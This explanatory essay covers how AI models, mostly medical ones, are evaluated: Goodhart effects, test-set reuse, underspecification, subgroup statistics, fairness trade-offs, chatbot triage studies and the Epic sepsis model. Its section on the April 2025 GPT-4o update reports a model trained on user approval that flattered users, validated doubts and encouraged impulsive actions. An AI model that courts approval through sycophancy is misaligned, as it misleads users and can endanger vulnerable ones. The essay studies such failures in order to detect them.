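
The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a hospital picks the candidate with the highest M out of 100, that candidate therefore scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, on average. G and ξ contribute equally to the differences in M, so on average only half of that score, about 1.8, comes from G.

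A hospital that expected 3.5 on G would be disappointed, but it has still chosen well, since a random candidate would average 0 and the highest of the 100 on G would have about 2.5. A longer search also helps. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates on M scores about 5.4 on M and 2.7 on G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional effect is the easiest kind to overcome, because anyone who knows how large the discrepancies tend to be can discount the winning score, here by half. Discounting corrects the hospital's expectations but does not give it a better model, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some divergence as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

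The metric does become less useful for choosing among the top candidates. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% on M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with bell curves this correlation falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

### When a harder search does harm

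The outcome is worse if the discrepancies have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal. As selection on M became stricter, the average goal rose, then dropped sharply, and ended up no higher than with no selection.

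An invented example behaves similarly. G is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for most models M equals G. But one model in 1,000 has seen some of the test answers during training, which adds between 5 and 50 to its score.

| Candidates searched | Average G of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 |

Searching 100 candidates gives a better result than searching 10. But among 10,000 candidates, about ten have seen the answers, and the one whose score gains most from this nearly always wins, regardless of how well it does on the goal.

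El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when the discrepancy between a metric and its goal is heavy-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates may be counterproductive, even if the metric and goal have a correlation of 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% could require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the metric remains an excellent guide under very strict selection.

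In the table, the longest search only brings the hospital back to an average model. It can do worse than average if the discrepancy depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and distinguished four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the metric becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
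| Benign | The metric loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

They found the strong form in a case where discrepancies were heavy-tailed and tended to be largest when the goal was lowest. Selecting on M therefore selected for large discrepancies, and so for goal values close to zero, the lowest possible value.

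With bell curves, they found that dependence leaves the outcome benign as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. The formula behind this result also bears on the two diagnoses. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A candidate with score M then has an average goal of

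M × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The denominator is the variance of M, which is positive, so selecting for a high M lowers the goal only if a + c is negative. This sum is also the covariance of M and G across all candidates. With bell curves, a metric that does harm under strict selection was therefore already negatively correlated with the goal before any selection. A metric that is positively correlated with the goal can become harmful only if the relationship changes at high scores, as it can with heavy tails.

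Feedback between a program and its users can produce such a change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. Their metric estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates why a test on fixed data can miss the problem.

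### A minority's losses as the discrepancy

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the discrepancy can still be enormous if a model with an ordinary score does terrible harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility as speculation. Such harm could fall on a small group of patients, for example.

In the earlier example of two models and two groups, overall accuracy is M = 0.9A + 0.1B, where A and B are the accuracies in the two groups. Suppose the goal gives both groups equal weight, so that G = 0.5A + 0.5B. Subtracting one from the other gives

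ξ = M − G = 0.4 × (A − B)

The discrepancy between the metric and the goal is proportional to the gap in accuracy between the groups. Model 1 is 90% accurate in both groups, so it has no discrepancy. Model 2, with accuracies of 95% and 60%, scores 91.5% on the metric and 77.5% on the goal, a discrepancy of 14 percentage points.

Whether a harder search does harm depends on how accuracy for A and accuracy for B are related among the candidate models. If models that are better for A are also better for B, raising M raises G. If each point of accuracy gained for A lowers accuracy for B by more than one point but fewer than nine, M rises while G falls. If this trade-off appears only among the highest-scoring models, the failure is an extremal Goodhart effect.

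The curves that Liang and colleagues found bend upward, so they do not fit the extremal pattern. Where accuracy on the minority fell as accuracy on the majority rose, the fall came before any rise in minority accuracy. In those experiments, the trade-off affected mediocre models more than the best ones.

### Reusing a test set for a decade

If optimisation easily ruined accuracy as a measure, the damage should be visible in image recognition, where researchers had competed on the same test pictures for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and period, and paid online workers to select those that showed the right object.

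"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" splits the difference between a model's scores on the old and new test pictures into three parts. One comes from tuning models to the old pictures, one from differences between the two sets of pictures, and one from chance. With 10,000 new pictures, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way.

Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, with 72.2% instead of 82.9%. The newer models' lead grew on the new pictures, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come from tuning to the old tests. For each point gained on the old test, models gained about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

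The new pictures were probably harder than the old ones. Recht and colleagues made two more versions of the new ImageNet test, using pictures that a larger share of workers had selected. Compared with the old score, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on the second, and 2.1 points higher on the third, which used the pictures selected most often. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

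This is good evidence against the most damaging kind of overfitting to a test set, but it doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount. The result may not carry over to a hospital that compares models on a few hundred patients. In a sample of 300, chance can move the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% by more than three points either way. The experiment also tested only whether accuracy on old pictures predicts accuracy on similar new ones, not whether accuracy was the right metric to optimise.

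### Equal scores, different behaviour

The ImageNet models ranged in accuracy from 21% to 83%. A hospital more often has to choose between models with nearly equal scores, and ranking them by score is then a much poorer guide. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's standard score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on those copies.

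They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways. The process then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found signs of this in several medical tasks:

- Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two that had similar calibration on familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.
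- Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain most of this, but probably not the variation for type IV, one of the darker types on the Fitzpatrick scale.
- Fifteen models for predicting acute kidney injury had similar scores on hospital records. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by differing amounts. Two models that differed only in their random numbers changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.
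- A thousand genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye performed similarly on British people. Their ranking on that group was only weakly related to their ranking on people the study classed as "non-British", with a correlation of 0.135.

Underspecification differs from the case of the surgical ink, where the most accurate model on past photographs has to use the ink. Here, an equally accurate model without the fault may exist, but we cannot identify it from the score, because M is the same for all the candidates while G varies. This is a limit of the metric rather than damage from optimisation, so a less intense search would not help. Adding a requirement might help, perhaps without reducing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the standard test.

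### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that exploits quirks in human evaluators to look preferable instead of giving better answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such models. A model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main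 reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then used similar evidence to choose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI compared these in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off, and some members discussed its sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched HH because the evaluations looked good and users liked it.

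The released model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent. An average over users is a poor way to detect such a risk. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If all 70 switched from approving to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Someone with a delusion may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with it, and the harm would then raise the score.

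Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not measure the effect of HH, because that version was in use for only a few days and the one that replaced it was also sycophantic.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, although it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. Some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the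 end of the year.

Both diagnoses fit part of this case. User approval was never a reliable sign of good advice, because people like agreement. But it helped identify bad answers, and it became less reliable once OpenAI trained the model to seek it. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal.

In *PROXIMA*, a study of simulated A/B tests, Amudala (2026) found that launch decisions based on early measures of user activity agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time, on average, across an advertising and a video dataset. But launching every change would have done equally well, since the long-term outcome favoured all 50 changes in one dataset and 29 of 30 in the other. Like Finley's 96.6%, the figure is high mostly because the rarer answer was seldom correct. In the video dataset, the early measure also pointed the opposite way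 from the overall long-term effect in 68% of the comparisons within user groups.

### Telling the two diagnoses apart

To tell whether a metric was always wrong or optimisation spoiled it, evaluators have to measure both the metric and the goal in models that were not chosen for their scores. A hospital could keep the models it rejected and have specialists count each one's missed cases and false alarms in every patient group. If accuracy is unrelated to how a group fares even among these models, the metric was wrong from the start. Optimisation is the more likely cause if the two are related among ordinary models but not among the top scorers, or if they stop being related once developers learn which metric counts.

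By this standard, the developers of the health-cost algorithm, like Finley, had a poor metric from the start. The algorithm would have favoured white patients even if they had trained only one model. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could score its earlier updates and rejected versions for sycophancy and compare those scores with user approval. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, so the problem had probably begun before HH.

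Measuring the goal itself is usually expensive, so evaluators may have to use a metric that nobody has optimised. In *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance*, Tafvizi, Avci and Sundararajan (2022) compared two models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. On held-out data, each model had a clearly lower loss than the other on the measure it was trained to minimise (0.36 against 0.48, and 0.19 against 0.24). Neither was trained to raise its AUC, and their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.89. Tafvizi and colleagues attribute the conflicting losses to Goodhart's law and trust the AUC because it is almost never a training target. That protection is limited, because developers who choose between models by their AUC are also optimising it.

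## Can results for subgroups be trusted and acted on?

A hospital that distrusts average accuracy can ask for a separate result for each group of patients. Each result is based on fewer people than the average, so chance affects it more. Even a reliable result may leave the hospital unsure what to do.

### How chance affects small groups

Suppose a model is right about 40 of the 50 patients in a group, an accuracy of 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

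margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. Here the margin is 11 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and getting it down to 3 points takes about 680. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because only the sick people in the group count. If ten of the 50 are ill and the model finds eight, the margin is roughly 25 points.

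An evaluator who checks many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If a model is exactly 80% accurate in each of 20 groups and the evaluator tests 50 people from each, the lowest result will be about 69% on average. Testing the suspicious group again on new patients would usually give a higher figure. The evaluator can also allow for the number of groups by widening each margin of error, here from 11 to 17 points, but then a group with a true accuracy of only 65% would be missed more often than not.

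### Borrowing from similar groups

Collecting more data is the best remedy, but it is impractical for some small groups. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heart-risk model tested on a few thousand people who represent the US population. Only about 1.3% of them, a few dozen at most, would be non-Hispanic African American men aged 39 to 52. But the sample also includes younger African American men and white men of the same age, and the model's scores for them provide useful evidence about the smaller group.

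To use that evidence, analysts fit a second statistical model to everyone's data. This model describes how the first model's scores depend on age, sex, race and other recorded facts, separately for people with and without the disease. The analysts then simulate scores for the small group and use them to calculate its AUC or false positive rate.

A simpler calculation shows the effect of borrowing. Suppose accuracy averages 85% across groups and typically varies by 4 points between them, and a group of 50 people scores 70%. Chance typically moves a result from 50 people by about 5 points. The best estimate of the group's accuracy is therefore 79%, which gives the group's own result a weight of 4²/(4² + 5²), or 39%, and the overall average the remaining 61%.

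Miller and colleagues tested their method on records of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. They treated each group's result in the full data as the truth and tried to recover it from samples of 5,000. Their estimates always had narrower margins of error than the ordinary method's and were often more accurate, especially for the smallest groups. But the margins were slightly too narrow, and the method can fail if the second model is wrong. In a simulation where race and age affected the scores in combination, using a second model that treated them separately made the estimates of AUC much worse than the ordinary method's, though a check on held-out data exposed the problem.

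Borrowing information from other groups to estimate a small group's results assumes that the groups are similar. If a model fails one group for a reason that doesn't affect the others, borrowing pulls that group's estimate towards the average and makes the failure look smaller than it is.

### Multicalibration and slice discovery

Multicalibration is a way to correct a model for many groups at once. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if its probabilities match the observed frequencies in every group on the list, at every level of predicted risk. The groups can overlap, so the same patient may count as a woman, as a person over 70 and as a woman over 70. For every group g and predicted risk v, the requirement is

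|share of people in g with prediction v who have the outcome − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as 0.05.

A program can achieve this through repeated repairs. It looks for a group and a risk level where the gap is larger than α, changes those people's prediction to the observed frequency, and searches again. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, only 20% of the women over 70 are ill. Changing these women's prediction to 20% lowers their average Brier score by (0.30 − 0.20)², or 0.01. If these women make up 1% of all patients, the overall score falls by 0.0001. If the program ignores very small sets of people, every repair lowers the overall score by at least a fixed amount. The score cannot fall below zero, so the repairs must end.

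The guarantee covers only the groups on the list, and it requires enough people in each group at each risk level. If there are only 50 women over 70 with a predicted risk of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. A multicalibrated model can also be useless to a group. If it gives everyone in the group the group's average risk, its predictions are calibrated for them but don't help identify who is ill.

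When nobody knows which groups to check, a program can search for "slices", sets of similar cases with a high error rate. This is called slice discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used one version, clustering, to look for hidden stratification. OODSelect is a related search that compares many models.

Clustering assumes that the numbers a program uses to describe each case include whatever sets apart the patients on whom the model fails. If they describe the lungs in an X-ray but nothing about the scanner, the program will not find a fault that affects one make of scanner. A batch of wrongly labelled cases can also look like a subgroup on which the model fails. Because the program picks the worst of very many possible subgroups, the error rate it finds will usually be too high, and someone has to check it on new patients.

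### Which groups evaluators choose

Most evaluators start from demographic categories. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex or race, while 19% used socioeconomic groups, such as people with a certain type of insurance, 14% used clinical groups and 5% used groups defined by scanner or hospital. Some studies used more than one kind of group, but none looked at disability.

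Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups that might be at risk. One tool predicts which blood tests doctors could skip, and a clinician thought it might be less reliable for patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate. Another is used to detect a heart muscle disease from electrical recordings of the heart. A developer warned that a pattern suggesting disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. The third predicts who will return to hospital, and interviewees worried about patients with limited English, a group that none of the 73 studies had examined.

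Most of these are informed suspicions rather than measured failures. But Mahamadou and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a breast-screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The system performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age, but less well on some groups defined by imaging or pathology.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, meaning its advice on how soon to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with symptoms only and once with measurements such as blood tests. Three physicians on the team decided the right advice for each of the 60 versions, and accepted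 either of two adjacent levels of urgency for half of them.

The researchers ran every vignette under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had given false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. These are the results for the 30 vignettes with only one right level:

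| Right advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers to emergency vignettes (52%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed more urgent care. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, reported that the tool had under-triaged more than half of emergencies, but did not mention that there were only four emergency vignettes.

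Those four cover just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The study's results give these numbers of under-triaged answers:

| | With measurements | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 52% is therefore an average of 88% for one condition and 16% for the other. The usual formula gives it a margin of error of 12 points, but that assumes 64 independent tests, and these were 16 variations on each of four texts. An anonymous reviewer objected in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the model had not really faced 960 tests if the variations hardly changed its answers. During review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Counting those answers would cut the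 under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The results by race are also uncertain. For ketoacidosis with measurements, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in four of eight answers and white patients in one of eight. Even if the 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. In the study's main comparison by race, it under-triaged Black patients in 19 answers (17.0%) and white patients in 16 (14.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that the true difference could range from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The study therefore can't show whether the tool treats the two groups equally.

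### The replication

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depended on the format of the questions and answers. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only the reference version of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a white man and there was no false reassurance or obstacle to care. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

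The original prompt resembled an exam. It demanded one of four letters, banned clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. The team compared it with three other formats:

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Within accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam rules | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
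| Original, without exam rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The overall result stayed between 79% and 84%, while the figure for emergencies varied threefold. ChatGPT Health's own answers to the same 60 vignettes were within the accepted range 80% of the time, so a reader could not tell from its overall result that it had trouble with asthma.

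The models' free-text advice was typically for these patients to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood reading was high. Two of the six tested models also served as judges, and they scored many of these answers as "within 24–48 hours". A clinician reviewed 23 answers sampled from across the vignettes and rated 20 as safe. Some of the 50% may therefore come from fitting a conditional plan to a four-point scale. But the models generated new answers for each format, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

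Models sometimes look better in free text. In an earlier experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in free text.

The replication shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the fair comparison is with its answers to the four reference vignettes, of which it under-triaged only one. That comparison makes the tool look better than it is, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptom-only asthma attack in 15 of 16 versions, all except the reference version. In the original format, the six other models under-triaged the same vignette in eight of 12 runs and made no other errors on the emergencies.

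Doctors may disagree about whether this is an error. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider the asthma attack an emergency for which no experienced clinician would delay care. The clinician who reviewed answers for the replication thought choices other than the emergency department were also defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

The replication did not address another Mount Sinai finding. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people at risk of suicide, but it did so for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood test results. Those results do not make such a patient safer, so this is clearly a failure regardless of how levels of urgency are judged.

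According to Medical Economics, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. OpenAI launched its health feature to US users in July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026), so the January results describe an earlier version.

### Larger tests of triage

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a collection that included 262 clear emergencies, enough to keep each model's margin of error below about 6 points. When the models had to choose a level from a list, their error rates on emergencies ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, so no single figure seems to describe how often "AI" misses emergencies. In free text, every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more, which supports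 the replication's finding about format. GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health in January, under-triaged 17% of clear cases across all levels when it chose from the list and 29% in free text.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 answers to emergency vignettes, or 5.5%. If all 415 answers were independent, the plausible range would be about 3% to 8%. When the researchers allowed for repeated use of the same vignettes and chatbots, the range widened to 1.8% to 15.9%. For vignettes that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

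Overall accuracy was only 53%, because the chatbots often recommended more urgent care than necessary, which accounted for 97% of their errors. Despite this poor average, they did fairly well for the patients in most danger, unlike ChatGPT Health, which did badly for such patients despite a respectable average. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked cases by urgency similarly and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels.

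A developer can't simply write a rule for "emergencies", because the chatbot's task is to work out which users are having one. The asthma result is easier to act on because people having an attack often mention that they have asthma. A developer could add a rule for attacks that an inhaler does not relieve, then check how many more people the chatbot sends to hospital unnecessarily.

### When fairness criteria conflict

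A reliable gap between groups is not always a fault that a developer can fix. Suppose a model misses 20% of the sick people in each of two groups of 1,000. Its positive predictive value is 80% in both groups, meaning that 80% of the people it flags are ill. The disease is more common in the first group.

| | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
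| Ill and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Healthy and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. The general formula is

false positive rate = prevalence/(1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never finds a case. More data and better training can reduce the errors, but cannot remove the conflict while the model remains imperfect.

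The developer could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more healthy people in the second group. At a rate of 20%, the model would flag 160 healthy people along with the 160 who are ill. Its predictive value would fall from 80% to 50%, and 120 more healthy people would get a false alarm, with no benefit to anyone.

Which criterion matters more depends on the decision. If a flag leads to surgery, predictive value matters because the patient needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. If a flag leads to detention, people who would have done no harm may care more about how often the model flags people like them. An imperfect model will fail at least one criterion whenever prevalence differs between subgroups, so an evaluator should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

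### Levelling down

Requiring a model to perform equally well across groups can also make it worse. Suppose a model finds 90% of cancers in group A, where 900 people have cancer, and 70% in group B. A developer who has to close the gap could randomly discard flags in group A until the model finds only 70% there too. The model would then miss 180 more cancers without helping anyone in group B, which philosophers call levelling down.

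A rule that requires equal sensitivity favours the degraded model. Worst-group sensitivity is 70% for both models, so it neither favours the degraded model nor shows the harm. An evaluator has to check each group's results before and after the repair, as well as the gap between groups.

Taking something from the better-served group can be justified when the groups compete for a limited resource. If a clinic has 100 places and group A fills most of them because the model is better at finding patients in A, flagging fewer people in A frees places for people in B. A cancer test usually involves no such competition, so the developer could instead lower the decision threshold in group B and accept more false alarms there. Calculating net benefit for group B alone can show whether the additional cancers found justify the additional false alarms.

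### Using a model only for some groups

Another option is selective deployment, which means using a model only for the groups it serves well. Suppose group A has 900 people with cancer and group B has 100. Doctors on their own find 75% of the cancers in each group. With the model, they would find 90% in group A but 60% in group B, and false alarms would stay the same.

| Policy | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Total |
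|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Model for everyone | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Model for group A only | 810 | 75 | 885 |

Using the model only for group A finds the most cancers and leaves nobody worse off than before. Keeping it from everyone until it works equally well for both groups would mean missing 135 more cancers in group A, which is a form of levelling down.

The main objection is that excluding group B from the model could make its care worse, creating the two-tier health service that Liu, Glocker and colleagues warned about. A hospital that relies on the model for most patients may employ fewer specialists, and its doctors may then find fewer than the 75% of cancers in group B assumed in the table. A developer that can already sell the model also has less reason to collect the data that would improve it for group B. If those data are missing because group B had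 poor access to care in the past, excluding the group prolongs that disadvantage. These objections are weaker if the hospital protects the existing service and the developer has to collect the missing data by a fixed date.

How the hospital defines the groups also matters. Few people would object if it didn't use a hip-fracture model on patients with deformed bones, because the deformity is a medical reason to expect errors. Excluding patients by race is much harder to defend. Race is usually a crude proxy for whatever causes the errors, so the hospital would withhold the model from some patients for whom it works well and use it on others for whom it doesn't.

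The evidence for excluding a group may be weak as well. If the 60% figure for group B comes from only 20 people with cancer, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, and the model may do no harm there. The hospital could run the model on group B without showing doctors the predictions, and compare them with the eventual diagnoses until there are enough cases to decide.

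## What have trials and deployed systems shown?

A hospital can rely on validation scores if tools that score well go on to help patients, but researchers have seldom checked whether they do. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases for studies of AI tools that advise clinicians in general adult medicine. They included only studies that gave clinicians the tool's output in time to act on it and compared the results with care without the tool. By the end of May 2026 they had found nine, six of them randomised trials. The review left out surgery, children's medicine and intensive care, so the total for all of medicine is higher. But developers publish thousands of prediction models for health care every year, according to Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*.

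### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

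Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Andrew Wong, then tested the model on their own hospital's records. Their 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. According to a press summary from NHLBI, a US government research institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%). The model still raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

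The two results differ mainly because the developers and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

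Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions. They scored it on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using only predictions made before a certain point in each stay.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
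| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Like the pneumothorax model that relied on chest drains, it did worst on patients whose condition nobody had yet noticed, the ones an alert could help most. Some loss of accuracy is normal early in a stay, when there is less information, but an AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing.

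Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. An Epic spokesperson responded to the criticism in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits to patients.

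In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the new version did unexpectedly badly.

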